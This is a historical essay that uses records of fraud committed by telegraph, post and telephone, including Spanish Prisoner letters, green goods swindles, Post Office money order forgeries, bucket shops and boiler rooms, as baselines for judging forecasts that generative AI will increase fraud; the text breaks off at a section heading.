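# What the telegraph, telephone, email and social media did to fraud, as baselines for AI

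## How a fraud works and what a baseline is

Fraud is getting money or property by deliberate deception. When the victim is an individual, people often call it a scam. The US mail fraud statute similarly covers schemes "for obtaining money or property by means of false or fraudulent pretenses", as the Supreme Court quoted it in *McNally v. United States* (Justia).

The telegraph, the telephone, email and social media each gave strangers a new way to reach victims. New frauds, new laws and large estimates of losses followed each one. Some people now forecast that generative AI (software that produces text, images and speech on request) will cause another rise in fraud. The earlier technologies offer a way to judge those forecasts, provided one is clear about what a technology can change.

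A new communication technology can change the prevalence of fraud (the share of people who fall victim in a given period, usually a year), its tactics (the methods used) and its losses (the sums taken). These can change independently. A gang that switches from letters to telephone calls changes its tactics but may still take the same sums from the same number of people. A fraud aimed at company finance departments can raise losses steeply while barely changing prevalence, because a few large payments outweigh thousands of small ones.

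### Five steps, and two frauds by post

Almost any fraud requires the offender to do five things: find a victim, make contact, win trust, collect the money, and keep it. Keeping it means escaping arrest and stopping the victim from reversing the payment or making an effective complaint. An offender who fails at any step earns nothing, so making one step easier helps only to the extent that the offender can complete the others.

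In the Spanish Prisoner fraud, a stranger writes that he is rich but in jail, and offers a share of his fortune to anyone who will advance a small sum to release it. By about 1800, convicts in France were sending such letters to rich people in the provinces whose addresses they got from newly arrived prisoners. According to *Proto-Spam* (The Appendix, 2013), an article based on Foreign Office and Metropolitan Police files, the letters were reaching Britain by the Peninsular War. New waves came about every twenty years, as civil wars in Spain supplied new stories.

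The letters that Paul Webb, a London shopkeeper, received in 1905 show how slowly the fraud worked. "Luis Ramos", supposedly in a military prison in Barcelona, wrote that he had £37,000 in an English bank. He said that the receipt was in a secret drawer of his confiscated luggage and that his fourteen-year-old daughter needed help. Webb telegraphed the prison chaplain, whom Ramos had named as go-between. More letters came, including one from the chaplain, in a different hand and on what looked like church stationery. After nearly a month of silence, the chaplain wrote that Ramos had died, and enclosed a will, a death certificate and a notice from a Spanish newspaper. He also asked for £59, the first request for money in any of the letters. Webb went to the police. The writer had already given himself away by sending Webb a letter addressed to a Mr. McGill.

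The swindlers put most of their effort into winning trust. Their methods of finding victims were cruder, and Ramos wrote to one man who had been dead for over twenty years. From 1897 the reference book *Who's Who* printed fuller entries on prominent people, which gave later swindlers a better way to find victims. In the 1930s and 1940s "Vincente Olivier" of Mexico City used it to send dozens of typewritten letters, with less of a story in each. Collecting the money could be as simple as waiting for a cheque, and Margaret McAllister, in Scotland, sent one for £60. Distance made it much easier to keep the money. When Mary Vooght of Cricklewood wrote to a magistrate in Murcia to check on her prisoner, the swindlers got hold of the letter. She later paid them £115, and the London police told her they could only forward the papers to the British ambassador in Madrid.

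The police files don't show how often such letters worked. They contain only what recipients chose to bring in, nobody knows how many letters were sent, and, as The Appendix notes, embarrassed victims often kept quiet.

The American "green goods" fraud offered people counterfeit banknotes, which they could not admit to wanting. Its circulars promised notes as good as real ones at about a tenth of face value. George Appo, who had worked in the trade, described the fraud in June 1894 to the Lexow committee, a New York State Senate inquiry into police corruption. The Indianapolis Journal's *Story Of A Criminal* reported his testimony. A "writer" took names mostly from the lists of mercantile agencies, firms that reported on traders' credit, and posted the circulars. Anyone interested had to reply by telegram and sign with a code such as "J. H. 106". A "steerer" met him at a hotel about fifty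 miles from New York, gave a password and took him to an empty store in the city.

There, a "turner" showed the victim real banknotes as samples of the counterfeits. Once the victim agreed to buy, the turner put the notes in a box on a shelf behind the desk, then lifted the desk lid to write a receipt. While the lid hid the shelf, a "ringer" behind the partition slid open a panel and swapped the box for one with a brick in it. The smallest sale Appo described was $300, for a promised $3,000 plus $250 towards travel. *People v. Albow*, an 1893 New York case on CounselStack, involved the same rate, $1,000 for $100. The first meeting in that case was in Poughkeepsie, one of the towns Appo named.

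Appo also said that the writer, who posted the circulars, and the backer, who supplied the real banknotes, each took half of the takings. The equal split suggests that reaching people was a large part of the business. The two of them paid everyone else: 5 percent to the steerer, $10 to the turner, $5 to the ringer and $5 to a "tailer", who followed the victim out of town. If the victim came back, the tailer posed as an officer and told him he could go to jail himself.

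That threat made the money easy to keep and the record unreliable. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *The Ages of Fraud Part 1* ranks green goods as the most common fraud of the nineteenth century, but the basis for the ranking is unclear because, by the same account, victims rarely reported it. The best hint of its scale is the amount of postage the swindlers bought. Multum in Parvo Library's *Counterfeit Money*, an 1895 pamphlet, reprints testimony to the Lexow committee by Benjamin Van Buren, a discharged chief clerk of the Jersey City post office, that the green goods men must have bought $500 or $600 worth of stamps a day. At the two-cent letter rate of the time, that would be 25,000 to 30,000 letters a day, but the figure rests on one former employee's guess.

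### The mail fraud statute

In 1866 Joseph Ware, solicitor of the US Post Office Department, wrote a letter about the economics of lotteries and "gift enterprises" that took money and sent no prize. *Uncovering the Legislative Histories of the Early Mail Fraud Statutes* (Abrams, 2021) reprints much of it. Ware thought these schemes ran "so cheaply and successfully" only because of the mails. Without circulars, the promoters would have had to advertise in newspapers, which was expensive and, in some states, risked prosecution. Victims sent hundreds of complaints blaming the Post Office for prizes that never came. State law seldom helped them, because breaking a promise did not count as obtaining money under false pretences.

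Congress responded in 1868 by making it unlawful to mail lottery circulars, but removed the criminal penalty before passing the law. Postal workers also hesitated to act, according to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *History of the Mail Fraud Statute*, because an older law punished them harshly for wrongly detaining letters. The stronger mail fraud statute of June 8, 1872 made it a misdemeanor to devise a scheme to defraud, plan to carry it out by correspondence, and mail or collect a letter to that end. The maximum penalty was a $500 fine and eighteen months in prison, and prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had lost money. Abrams argues that Congress meant chiefly to protect the postal system. The statute required judges to set the punishment according to how far the scheme had abused the post office.

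The 1889 revision targeted "green goods" swindles, in which people pretended to sell counterfeit money. Anthony Comstock, a postal inspector and moral campaigner, reported more than 1,500 complaints about them in a year and a half, and Congress passed the amendment he recommended. *An act to punish dealers and pretended dealers in counterfeit money* lists the swindlers' own slang, including "sawdust swindle" and "green cigars". Its provisions on false names were probably more useful in practice. They let the Postmaster General require anyone who collected mail under a suspect name to appear and prove his identity, and send the letters to the dead-letter office if he didn't.

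Comstock had described replies arriving by post under invented names. Five years after the revision, Appo testified that replies always came by telegraph, over which the dead-letter office had no power. Operators may well have been using telegrams already, so the law may not have caused the change. Congress revised the statute again in 1909 and dropped the requirement that the scheme work by correspondence. A judge had rejected one prosecution under that requirement because the victim first heard from the swindler through a newspaper advertisement.

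### What each technology made cheaper

Cheap postage had already made it less expensive to contact victims. The telegraph cut the time a message took between distant towns from days to minutes, and telegraph money orders sped up payment in the same way, so its effect should appear mainly in contact and collection. The telephone let the offender talk to the victim and answer a doubt as soon as it came up, where Ramos's chaplain needed another letter and another week. This makes trust easier to win, although every call still takes a person's time. *Private Cops on the Fraud Beat* (Balleisen, 2009) describes how, by the 1920s, American stock swindlers were running "boiler rooms", where teams of salespeople pitched shares by telephone to targets from "suckers lists" of people who had fallen for earlier schemes.

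Email made each additional message almost free. Social media made victims easier to find, because people post details about their relatives, jobs and bereavements that Ramos may have had to dig out of death notices. An invented or stolen profile also helps a fraudster gain trust.

Generative AI can help offenders find targets, contact them and win their trust. A language model can sort through personal details, write to each target fluently in the target's own language, and keep up the conversation for weeks. Voice-cloning software can imitate a relative or an employer. AI helps less with the last two steps, collecting and keeping the money. It can forge documents that help to open a bank account, but offenders still depend on banks, payment companies and people willing to lend their accounts. Making persuasion easier should therefore produce a good deal more fraud if persuasion is what has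 held offenders back, but the effect should be smaller if most attempts fail when the money has to move.

### When people could be reached

Fraud through a channel can reach only the people who use that channel, so the dates when people adopted each technology limit how much, and how early, it could have affected fraud.

| Technology | Start | Business | Ordinary households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | Washington–Baltimore line, 1844 | Newspapers, brokers and railways by the 1850s | Occasional telegrams, delivered by messenger |
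| Telephone | Patent 1876, first commercial exchange 1878 | 1880s | About a third of US households in 1920, three in five in 1950, nine in ten in 1970 |
| Email | First message between networked computers, 1971 | 1990s | About half of US households online by 2001 |
| Social media | Facebook opens to the general public, 2006 | Company pages from 2007 | About half of US adults by 2011 |

The telephone took some ninety years to reach nearly every American home, and fraudsters could call only the households that had one. Generative AI is different because the victim does not need to use it. Like Olivier's typewriter, it is a tool for the offender, and it works through channels that most people already have. Any effect on fraud could therefore come much sooner after its introduction, which for the general public was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

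### Baselines

A baseline is what we would expect from past cases or the existing trend if AI had no special effect. Suppose 10 million people use a channel, 1 percent of them fall victim to fraud each year, and each victim loses $1,000. Losses total $100 million a year. Five years later, 20 million people use the channel and annual losses have doubled to $200 million, but the average user still loses $10 a year and still has a 1 percent risk of falling victim. The baseline is $200 million because growth in users alone would produce that total, so none of the increase needs to be attributed to a new technology. If losses had instead reached $260 million, only the $60 million above the baseline would need another explanation, even though the total would have risen by $160 million.

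Real figures add a complication, since agencies see only the reported loss, the money that victims tell them about:

reported loss = users × prevalence among users × average loss per victim × share of losses that victims report

If victims in the example report one dollar in ten, the first year's reported total is $10 million. If a publicity campaign then persuades them to report one dollar in five, the total will double with no change in fraud. Choosing a baseline also takes judgment. People who join a channel late may be older or poorer than those who joined early, and easier or harder to deceive, so the risk per user might have changed anyway.

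When losses depart from the baseline, it matters whether the change lasts. A lasting shift is a change in the level or make-up of fraud that persists after the novelty, shock or reporting change that caused it has passed. A spike falls back once its cause ends or a countermeasure works. The waves of Spanish Prisoner letters that came with successive wars look like spikes, as far as one can tell from police files.

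Displacement means that offenders move to another channel, payment method, place or victim when something blocks the one they were using. For example, Van Buren said that after newspapers reported that the New York post office was stopping green goods circulars, men brought big bundles of what he took to be the same circulars to his office in Jersey City. Other operators switched to "red goods", offering village postmasters postage stamps at 35 to 50 cents on the dollar. According to a newspaper story in the Multum in Parvo Library pamphlet, that scheme did poorly because there were only so many postmasters. Displacement can be partial, so blocking a fraud may do some good even when the offenders move on. Displacement also means that a rise in fraud on one channel doesn't prove that fraud rose overall, since it may have fallen on another.

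### Why the evidence differs by era

Different people had reason to keep records in each period. Records of telegraph fraud are mainly Post Office files and court reports, which describe methods in detail but only in cases that somebody noticed. Evidence on telephone fraud comes largely from hearings, prosecutions and interviews with offenders, so it overrepresents those who were caught. For email, researchers got inside a few spam and phishing operations and measured them directly, but only for short periods. Social media fraud is recorded in complaints, company documents and payment records. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has collected complaints only since 2000.

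Earlier totals exist, but they are weak evidence. Balleisen cites estimates from the 1920s that put American fraud losses above $3 billion to $4 billion a year, and describes their factual basis as almost always "murky".

No one can reliably chart total fraud from the 1840s to the present. Comparison across eras works better for mechanisms: which step became cheaper, whom offenders could reach, and where they went when something stopped them. Amounts can be compared only within a single data series collected the same way throughout. Where nobody counted fraud, as with the telegraph, the lack of a measured rise in prevalence is not evidence that prevalence stayed level.

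## The telegraph, from Post Office files and court reports

The Electric Telegraph Company, founded in 1846, helped turn the British telegraph from a railway tool into a commercial service. By 1854 businesses, above all stockbrokers, sent most telegrams. *Communications Technology, Crime, and Regulation* (Dickinson, 2024), a doctoral thesis based on newspaper reports and Post Office files, traces how the range of victims widened as more people used the network.

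### From the stock market to the front door

A Liverpool newspaper reported a "Stock Exchange Telegraph Fraud" in November 1847. In April 1848 the London market received false news by telegraph that France had declared war on Austria, that the Emperor of Russia was dead and that Rothschild's bank in Paris had failed. Prices swung, and anyone who had placed trades beforehand could profit. A false report of rebellion in Ireland that July was first taken for a political hoax, but it then emerged that someone had dealt heavily in public securities. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the House of Commons that nobody could prevent such frauds. The government had the power to take over the telegraph, but ministers thought that would cost the country more than it saved.

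False market news is older than the electric telegraph. In the hoax of 1814, described in an article on Dickens Journals Online, three men, two of them dressed as French officers, drove through London scattering notes announcing that Napoleon was dead, and government securities rose. The hoaxers needed costumes, a carriage and four horses, and a crowd saw them, whereas a telegraph hoaxer only had to pay for a message and never had to appear in person. The telegraph also put brokers in a worse position, because if they stopped to check news that was true, somebody else would trade on it first.

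Later, banks and brokers in London and Paris received telegrams that seemed to come from a banking house in Constantinople, ordering them to sell large amounts of Turkish stock. The forged orders totalled about £2 million and only partly succeeded. Dickinson dates them to 1876 but cites a newspaper of 8 August 1872. If the citation is right, the forger had sent them by then.

Other offenders read or altered genuine messages. In Berlin in 1854, telegraph employees showed accomplices the despatches about public funds before passing them on. Bankers noticed when they repeatedly found that someone had already bought up the securities they had orders to buy. In a case reported in 1861, opium speculators in Bombay could not corrupt the current telegraph staff, so they hired former employees. These men cut the line from Galle, in Ceylon, attached their own instrument and battery, and altered messages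 about the opium market as they passed. A court convicted a wealthy speculator of instigating the scheme.

Once firms were used to acting on telegrams, forgers could send one to make a visitor's story believable. Several firms of solicitors paid callers after receiving a telegram, supposedly from a client or another firm, that promised repayment by that evening's post. They discovered the fraud when they wrote to confirm the payment. Railway officials received a telegram about a purse left on a train, and soon afterwards a well-dressed passenger arrived, said the purse was his and asked for a small loan until the evening. In 1900 a Glasgow stockbroking firm lost several thousand pounds by buying shares on a forged telegram from "Merton", a name it knew.

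Households were victims too. In 1866 a man called at houses where only women were at home and collected payment for telegrams that were just blank paper in large envelopes. He did this three times before anyone caught him. He never had to use the telegraph, because people knew that telegrams came by messenger. *The Victorian Ancestor of an Internet Scam* (Beach Combing, 2016) reprints an 1878 newspaper report of a trick that did use the telegraph. The swindler found out the name and address of a man who worked away from home all day, then telegraphed the man's wife in his name. He told her to pay a messenger who would bring a parcel, and not to open it until her husband came back. The wife happened to be out, which saved her £4. The journalist thought the trick would often work, because telegrams still impressed people who seldom received them.

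The move from brokers to other businesses to households matches the growth in telegraph use only roughly. The blank envelopes of 1866 came before most of the forgeries on solicitors, banks and railways. Newspapers were also more likely to report an ingenious new trick than a repeat of an old one. Dickinson suspects that businesses fell for forged telegrams more readily than women at home, who often checked before paying, but she warns that selective reporting could explain the difference.

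### How a telegraph money order travelled

The evidence is much better for the telegraph money order, because Post Office investigators kept a record of each known forgery and of the rules that officials adopted in response. The order let one person pay in cash at a post office and another collect it at a distant one the same day. When the Post Office proposed a trial in 1888, the Treasury at first refused unless the conditions "absolutely" excluded fraud. It relented in March 1889, provided the charge to customers was high enough to cover any losses. The service opened on 2 September 1889.

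An order went through these steps:

1. The sender paid at the office of issue. A clerk wrote the details on an "A form" and passed it to a telegraphist.
2. Many messages had to pass through a transmitting office on the way. A telegraphist there wrote the incoming message on a "B form", and a colleague sent it on from that form.
3. At the office of payment, a telegraphist wrote the message on a "C form". This went to the counter, where the payee collected the money.
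4. The office of issue also posted a paper advice of the order to the office of payment, which expected it by the next day.

The office of payment did not wait for the advice to arrive by post, since customers were paying for speed, so a missing advice could expose a forgery only after the money had been paid out. Anyone who could slip a false B or C form into the right pile could create an order that nobody had paid for, and telegraph staff were best placed to do that.

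### Four frauds and the rules that followed

The first recorded fraud came two years and two months after the launch. On 3 November 1891, Samuel Bryant, a telegraphist at the Central Telegraph Office in London, was working in Dover when he handled a genuine order from Canterbury to Folkestone. Six days later, back in London, he copied its number and office of issue onto a B form, invented a sender and an amount, and made the order payable at Borough High Street. He put the form among some press messages, and a colleague sent it on. Bryant then destroyed the form and collected the money under a false name.

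No paper advice followed, because nobody had bought an order. The Borough office should have reported this the next day but didn't, and a clerk at the Money Order Office failed to tell his supervisor. The Confidential Enquiry Branch, which investigated the fraud, heard about it eight days later and called the clerk "slack". Bryant pleaded guilty to forgery and lost his job. From then on a supervisor at each transmitting office had to countersign the B form before anyone could send it on. Officials also considered having the paying office telegraph the office of issue to ask whether the order was real, but decided that one fraud did not justify this stronger check.

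The second forger used a C form, which the new rule did not cover. On 23 August 1892 David Davies, a sorting clerk and telegraphist in Swansea, wrote one out as if an order for "D. D. Davies" had just arrived. He left it with the others, a messenger took it to the counter, and Davies collected the money there himself. This time the office reported the missing advice the next morning, and Davies was identified by his handwriting.

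Phillips, the director of the Confidential Enquiry Branch, now pressed for the confirming telegram. He conceded that there had been only two frauds, but said it took "time for the possibilities of fraud to suggest themselves to the dishonest". The controller of the Money Order Office thought the losses too small to justify the extra work. In January 1893 the Post Office extended countersigning to the paying offices but made no other change. Later that year a committee argued for lower charges because fraud had cost so little.

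In October 1894 a group of staff got past the countersignature check by forging the signature. B and C forms went missing while two Post Office employees, Sturman and Record, were on duty. Cooper, whose handwriting the Central Telegraph Office was unlikely to recognise, filled them in for three orders of £25 each. Sturman forged a supervisor's signature on the backs. Record and another employee put the forms where telegraphists and counter clerks would pick them up, and someone the investigators never identified collected the money. As in the green goods trade, each man had his own job. The paying office again failed to report the missing advices, and clerks discovered the fraud only when they checked the accounts.

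The size of the orders changed official opinion. A committee warned in February 1895 that nothing would stop such a group from forging several telegrams for £50 each. It recommended confirming orders of £10 or more, which made up 11.3 percent of the total, even though those customers might have to wait. Before the Post Office acted, another group of staff and outsiders, in Manchester, forged orders between 23 July and 21 August 1895 and collected the money at several offices. Investigators caught the group because a telegraphist it had asked for help reported the scheme.

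Phillips then asked for a threshold of £5. The Post Office chose £10, and on 27 August 1895 it ordered paying offices to telegraph the office of issue about any order of that size and wait for the reply before paying. In October 1896 it added a central check. Paying offices had to forward each paid telegram the same day, so that clerks could compare its serial number with those in use at the office of issue.

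For the next five years the investigators recorded no successful fraud above £10. In July 1898 a telegraph clerk named Sisley signalled false orders for £7 and £8 directly onto the wire, where neither confirmation nor countersigning applied. He may have chosen the amounts to stay under the threshold. He was easy to identify because he had been working the instrument. In December 1898 White, who was in charge of the Kilburn High Road office, sent a false order for £20. The request for confirmation arrived while someone else was working with him, and the fraud failed. If he had been alone, he could have confirmed the order himself.

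### Dropping the confirming telegram

The Telegraph Branch and the Money Order Office wanted fewer checks. Sending an ordinary money order by post was cheaper, and the telegraph version offered little except speed. In November 1899 Phillips accepted that any large financial business would lose some money to fraud, but he warned that if the Post Office relaxed or withdrew the rule, fraud would return on a scale that "might even be gigantic".

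The lack of recent losses weakened Phillips's case. In May 1903 his own branch reported that forgery of these telegrams by staff had cost the taxpayer £163 between 1889 and 1902, and nothing from 1899 onwards. Phillips could argue that the checks were working, but his opponents could reply that the Post Office was delaying thousands of honest payments to prevent a trivial loss. In 1905 the Post Office withdrew the confirming telegram, keeping the option of restoring it by special instruction, and told staff to verify anything suspicious, preferably by telephone.

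Phillips was right that fraud would return. From 1907 the investigators recorded more and costlier forgeries by staff. In May of that year they found that a sub-postmaster in Ireland had facilitated frauds worth £367 in four days, more than twice the total loss for 1889–1902. He returned the money to avoid prosecution. In August a counter clerk in Mansfield made up orders that had never been telegraphed and hid them with false entries in the accounts. By 1912 a staff member had forged a telegram asking a member of the public to send a money order.

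"Gigantic" was an exaggeration, at least for the frauds the Post Office found. In 1925 the investigators proposed bringing back some form of confirmation, and the Post Office declined, partly because losses were still fairly small. It recovered some of the money from the wages of dishonest staff and fined careless ones. The largest sums Dickinson reports are from 1957, when prices were several times higher than at the time of Phillips's warning. A former employee obtained £1,300 by telephoning falsely coded orders to paying offices, and an outsider working with an officer of the Central Telegraph Office obtained more than £2,000.

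Dickinson concludes that the strict rules worked and that relaxing them made fraud easier. Some direct evidence supports this. The confirming telegram stopped White, and in 1925 the investigators judged that it would have prevented most of the staff frauds they were then seeing. The timing is much weaker evidence, because there were so few cases. The service had two organised frauds in the six years before August 1895. If such frauds occurred at random at that rate, about a fifth of five-year periods would have none. The Post Office also introduced the check just after the two worst cases, when a quieter period was likely anyway.

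Several other rules changed over the same years. The serial-number check of 1896 may partly explain the quiet period. In 1900 the Post Office relaxed countersigning, and in 1901 the Postmaster General ruled that suspected frauds must go through other branches before they reached the investigators, which gave offenders more time. In 1902 the Post Office raised the limit for a single order to £40. Cheaper rates and wider use also made it easier for staff to hide a false order among the real ones, so a fair comparison would need frauds per order sent.

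The withdrawal of the confirming telegram also does not fully explain the later cases. The investigators' list includes a forged order for £35 from January 1905, a month before the date on the draft of the new rules. The Mansfield clerk was responsible for the money order work at his own counter, so he could probably have invented a confirmation as well. Most likely, the confirming telegram blocked one kind of forgery, and its removal contributed to the later rise by an unknown amount. Nearly all the offenders were insiders who knew the forms and could watch the rules change, so these cases are weak evidence about frauds by strangers on the public.

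### Bucket shops

In the United States, telegraph companies sold swindlers a steady supply of market prices. The stock ticker, a telegraph that Edward Calahan invented in 1867, printed prices from the exchange floor in brokers' offices, hotels and saloons. From 1877, "bucket shops" used those prices to take bets. The customer seemed to be buying shares or grain through a broker, but the shop bought nothing. In *Where the Common People Could Speculate*, Hochfelder (2006) reconstructs the business from court cases and the archives of the exchanges and of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company.

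At Haight and Freese, a bucket shop chain with about seventy branches, a customer could "buy" ten shares at $50 by putting down a margin of 3 percent, or $15, plus commission. If the price rose, the shop owed him the gain. If it fell by 3 percent, to $48.50, the shop kept his $15 unless he paid in more. Regular brokers required a margin of 10 percent and a minimum of a hundred shares, so their customers needed far more money but could withstand a larger fall.

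Some shops arranged the dip themselves. Most customers bet that prices would rise, so when many had bet on the same stock, the shop placed a sell order for a minimum lot on the real exchange, well below the current price. The low price appeared on the ticker and the shop closed out its customers. If 200 customers had each put $15 on a stock at $50, selling a hundred real shares at $48.50 would cost the shop about $150 and win it $3,000. Shops also posted prices several minutes late and refused orders they knew would win. Shops in several cities banned Jesse Livermore, later a celebrated speculator, for winning too often.

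A bet that both sides understand is gambling, and most states outlawed bucket shops for that reason in the 1880s. The bet becomes fraud when the shop rigs the price or lets customers think they own shares. Ridgway Bowker, a sixty-year-old typesetter in Philadelphia, had never invested before he answered a Haight and Freese advertisement in 1903. He opened an account with $150, kept adding money to protect his margin, and lost $3,200, most of his retirement savings.

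No one knows how many customers were in Bowker's position. Hochfelder's *Partners in Crime* cites reformers' estimate of 5,000 bucket shops by 1890 and a claim by the journalist Merrill Teague that customers lost $100 million a year. The shops left no business records, and both figures come from people who were campaigning against the shops.

The exchanges tried to cut off the bucket shops' access to prices. In August 1887 Abner Wright, president of the Chicago Board of Trade, the city's grain exchange, threw two telegraph companies' instruments out of the building. That December he had unidentified cables in the basement cut with an axe, but they were the lines to the police and fire departments. The courts were a bigger obstacle, repeatedly ordering the exchange to keep supplying the bucket shops. Judges saw little difference between a bucket shop bet and a trade on the exchange floor,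 which rarely led to the delivery of actual grain.

From 1890 to 1892 the Board of Trade stopped distributing prices altogether. Few bucket shops closed. Most used prices from other exchanges or got Chicago's secretly. Meanwhile, the Board's members lost clients. Western Union had little reason to help the Board. Its president told Congress in 1890 that 46 percent of its message traffic was "purely speculative", and a trade journal estimated the company's yearly income from seven bucket shop chains at nearly $1 million.

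In 1905 the Supreme Court ruled that the Board of Trade owned its quotations and could refuse to supply them. By then the Board had spent about $120,000 on litigation and faced 248 injunctions. A 1909 federal law banned bucket shops in the District of Columbia, and the Justice Department used it against chains with offices in Washington. By the end of 1915, 38 years after the first bucket shops opened, an official of the New York Stock Exchange had declared the bucket shop dead.

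The end of the bucket shops looks like a lasting shift in one type of fraud, but it didn't end fraud on small investors. In 1916 thousands of former bucket-shop customers opened accounts with regular brokers. After the First World War, newspapers warned of a new kind of swindler who persuaded people to exchange Liberty Bonds, the government's war bonds, for worthless shares.

### Tapped wires and the wire con

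A person who received prices or race results before everyone else could trade or bet on a certainty. Both armies in the American Civil War learned to tap telegraph lines by attaching a fine copper wire to the cable, and some of the men who knew how used the skill after the war. According to Bunk's *The Wiretappers Who Invented a High-Tech Crime*, a former signal clerk named George Crowdrey plotted in 1867 to divert companies' telegrams and pass the contents to a group of Chicago businessmen. Bucket shops also tapped brokers' wires, but bribery could be simpler. Hochfelder reports that in 1909 the Board of Trade's investigators found nine Western Union employees in Pittsburgh, three of them managers, who had been secretly supplying prices to bucket shops for five years.

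Delaying the news of horse races worked as well as stealing it. An English newspaper reported in 1885 that men had cut telegraph wires so that bookmakers would keep taking bets on races already run. Clerks at the Central Telegraph Office worked with accomplices, who telegraphed bets before a race. The clerk held the telegram until he knew the result, then wrote in the winner's name and forwarded it.

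Around the turn of the century, American swindlers began falsely offering access to delayed race results. The linguist David Maurer, who learned about the game from confidence men, described it in *The Big Con* (1940). In the "wire", one swindler posed as a Western Union official who could hold up race results for a few minutes. He sent the victim to a betting room where the clerks, the other gamblers and the telegraph service were fake. The victim won a little, then staked a large sum on a supposedly certain winner and lost it through a staged misunderstanding, such as whether the tip had been for the horse to win or to come second. Like the buyer of green goods, he had good reason not to report the fraud.

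### What the archives can and cannot show

The first fraud recorded in the archives on British market news came within about two years of the first telegraph company. The first on inland telegraph money orders came two years and two months after the service began, and the first on international orders, which opened with Germany in 1898, came after more than eleven years. Phillips was therefore right that an early period without recorded fraud proves little. The intervals are upper limits, because earlier frauds may have gone unrecorded.

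A forgery at the London Stock Exchange shows how far known losses to fraud can differ from actual losses. In 1872 and 1873 someone put counterfeit one-shilling stamps on telegram forms at the exchange's telegraph office and kept the customers' money. Stanley Gibbons' *The 1872-73 stock exchange forgery* (2020) blames one or more counter clerks, who took the payments and applied the stamps, but The Postal Museum says the culprit has still not been definitively identified. According to Linn's Stamp News, nobody noticed the fakes until a young stamp collector spotted them a quarter of a century later, and the loss may have reached £50,000. That would have taken a million stamps, so the actual loss may be much lower. Even a tenth of that amount would be about thirty times the £163 that the Post Office knew it had lost to forged money order telegrams.

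The correspondence between Post Office branches is unusually good evidence of officials' motives. It shows them weighing fraud against speed, revenue and reputation, and knowingly leaving gaps when a check would have harmed these too much. The same motives shaped what they wrote down. Phillips worried that even a trial would teach others the method. The investigators concentrated on frauds against the Post Office itself or by its staff, so a woman who paid for an envelope of blank paper would not normally appear in their files.

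Changes in policy also distort the numbers. Between 1899 and 1907 the Post Office dismissed 210 to 269 staff a year for dishonesty of all kinds and prosecuted 72 to 116. Between 1927 and 1932 it dismissed slightly fewer, 198 to 235 a year, but prosecuted 203 to 239. From the prosecutions alone, crime by staff would seem to have doubled.

Historians don't have even a doubtful series of that kind for telegraph frauds on the public, so the prevalence of these frauds and the total losses are unknown.

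## The telephone, from hearings, prosecutions and interviews with offenders

American stock swindlers were already running boiler rooms in the 1920s, when only about a third of US households had a telephone. This probably didn't hurt the swindlers much, because the households that could afford a telephone were also the most likely to have savings. Federal laws of 1933 and 1934 required companies to register new shares and brokers to register themselves, but a salesman could avoid American regulators by calling from another country. In the late 1940s, salesmen in Toronto telephoned Americans to sell them shares in doubtful Canadian mines.

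By 1970 nine in ten households had a telephone, and long-distance calls were becoming cheap enough for callers in one room to try the whole country. Fraudulent telemarketers of the 1970s and 1980s favoured Florida and then Southern California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Telemarketing Scams Expected to Get Slicker* (1990). After the 1987 crash put investors off shares, callers also offered rare coins, oil leases and diamonds, as Time reported in about 1989. A company in Tulsa sold stakes in a "secret process" for turning volcanic sand from Costa Rica into gold. Other callers told people they had won a car or a fur coat and need only buy some vitamins to claim it. This pitch let them sell to people who would never have bought shares from a stranger.

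In July 1990 two convicted boiler-room operators described telephone fraud to a House subcommittee. One, who testified in a black hood under the alias John Albright, said that companies he had worked with took more than $75 million. William Overtoom, a deputy district attorney, testified that Orange County, California, had about 200 fraudulent boiler rooms, with sales of up to $1 billion a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Southland Is Nation's 'Boiler-Room Capital,' House Hearing Told* also reports that a local task force had arrested 36 people in two years and won 14 convictions. If Overtoom's count was right, that was about one arrest for every five or six rooms.

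Overtoom added that, by officials' estimates, at least 85 percent of the country's boiler rooms were not under investigation. Officials can only guess how many rooms they have not investigated. The prosecutors at the hearing also had some reason to choose high figures, because they were asking for new powers to seize assets.

### How a room worked

Edward Gould, who ran phone rooms in Las Vegas, gave a fuller account to the Senate Special Committee on Aging in March 1996, three weeks before he was sentenced for racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering. His testimony is in the committee's *Telescams Exposed* (1996).

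A lead broker mailed out cards announcing a grand prize and asking the recipient to fill in a form. He sold the completed forms to boiler rooms for about a dollar each. A "fronter", usually someone with no experience, then rang these people and read from a script. Fronters could charge no more than $900 and might make three or four sales a day. Gould said his rooms lost money on these sales after paying for the leads, the fronter's commission of up to 35 percent and a telephone bill of $40,000 to $100,000 a month. The purpose of the first sale was to identify people who would pay.

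Those people went to a "reloader", who asked for $3,000, $5,000 or $10,000. The customer had received the vitamins they first bought, so the company seemed honest, and paying again looked like a way to win back the earlier payment. Nevada allowed only one sale to the same person every thirty days, so reloaders called between sales just to chat. By about the fifth to eighth purchase, many customers were running out of credit. A reloader might then tell them to borrow against their house, or threaten to tell their spouse. In Orange County, rooms also had a "closer", a more experienced salesman who took over from the fronter as soon as someone showed interest.

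Nevada officials had to approve the script and, according to Gould, took 6 percent of the company's gross income as a fee. The script therefore contained no lies, but a salesman could still add, "God willing, you're going to get that car." Some customers received prizes. The "21-foot boat" was a rubber dinghy from a firm called the 21-Foot Boat Company, and it cost Gould about $4.50. A car, worth at most $7,500, went only to customers who had already paid one company $75,000 or more.

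When a customer stopped buying, or the company closed, the owner sold the name to other rooms for $5 to $20. Gould had about 80,000 names. He also ran "recovery rooms", which used such lists to ring people who had already lost money and offer to get it back for a fee. The committee's chairman described a 78-year-old widow who heard from more than 50 operations in a year and sent them her life savings of $182,000. Because the same person could be defrauded many times, telephone selling could raise losses much faster than the share of people defrauded. Complaints are also a poor guide to the number of victims, since one victim could file a complaint against each operation.

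Rooms closed before complaints led to action. Gould's three companies lasted seven, five and six months. Stephen Bederson, the second witness in 1990, said his Irvine company aimed to take as much as possible within about two months, before the customer asked about the "guaranteed" refund. Operators bought dormant corporations so a new room could claim to have been in business for five or ten years. Time found that they usually called only people in other states, so the local police heard no complaints. It also found that they insisted on credit cards because they could collect from the bank before buyers changed their minds.

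Gould had reasons to please the senators, and he boasted of having been the most sought-after reloader in Las Vegas. His account of the jobs in a room is still fairly reliable because it closely matches what the two Californians had told the House six years earlier, but no similar testimony supports his figures for costs and takings.

### Forty-seven convicted telemarketers

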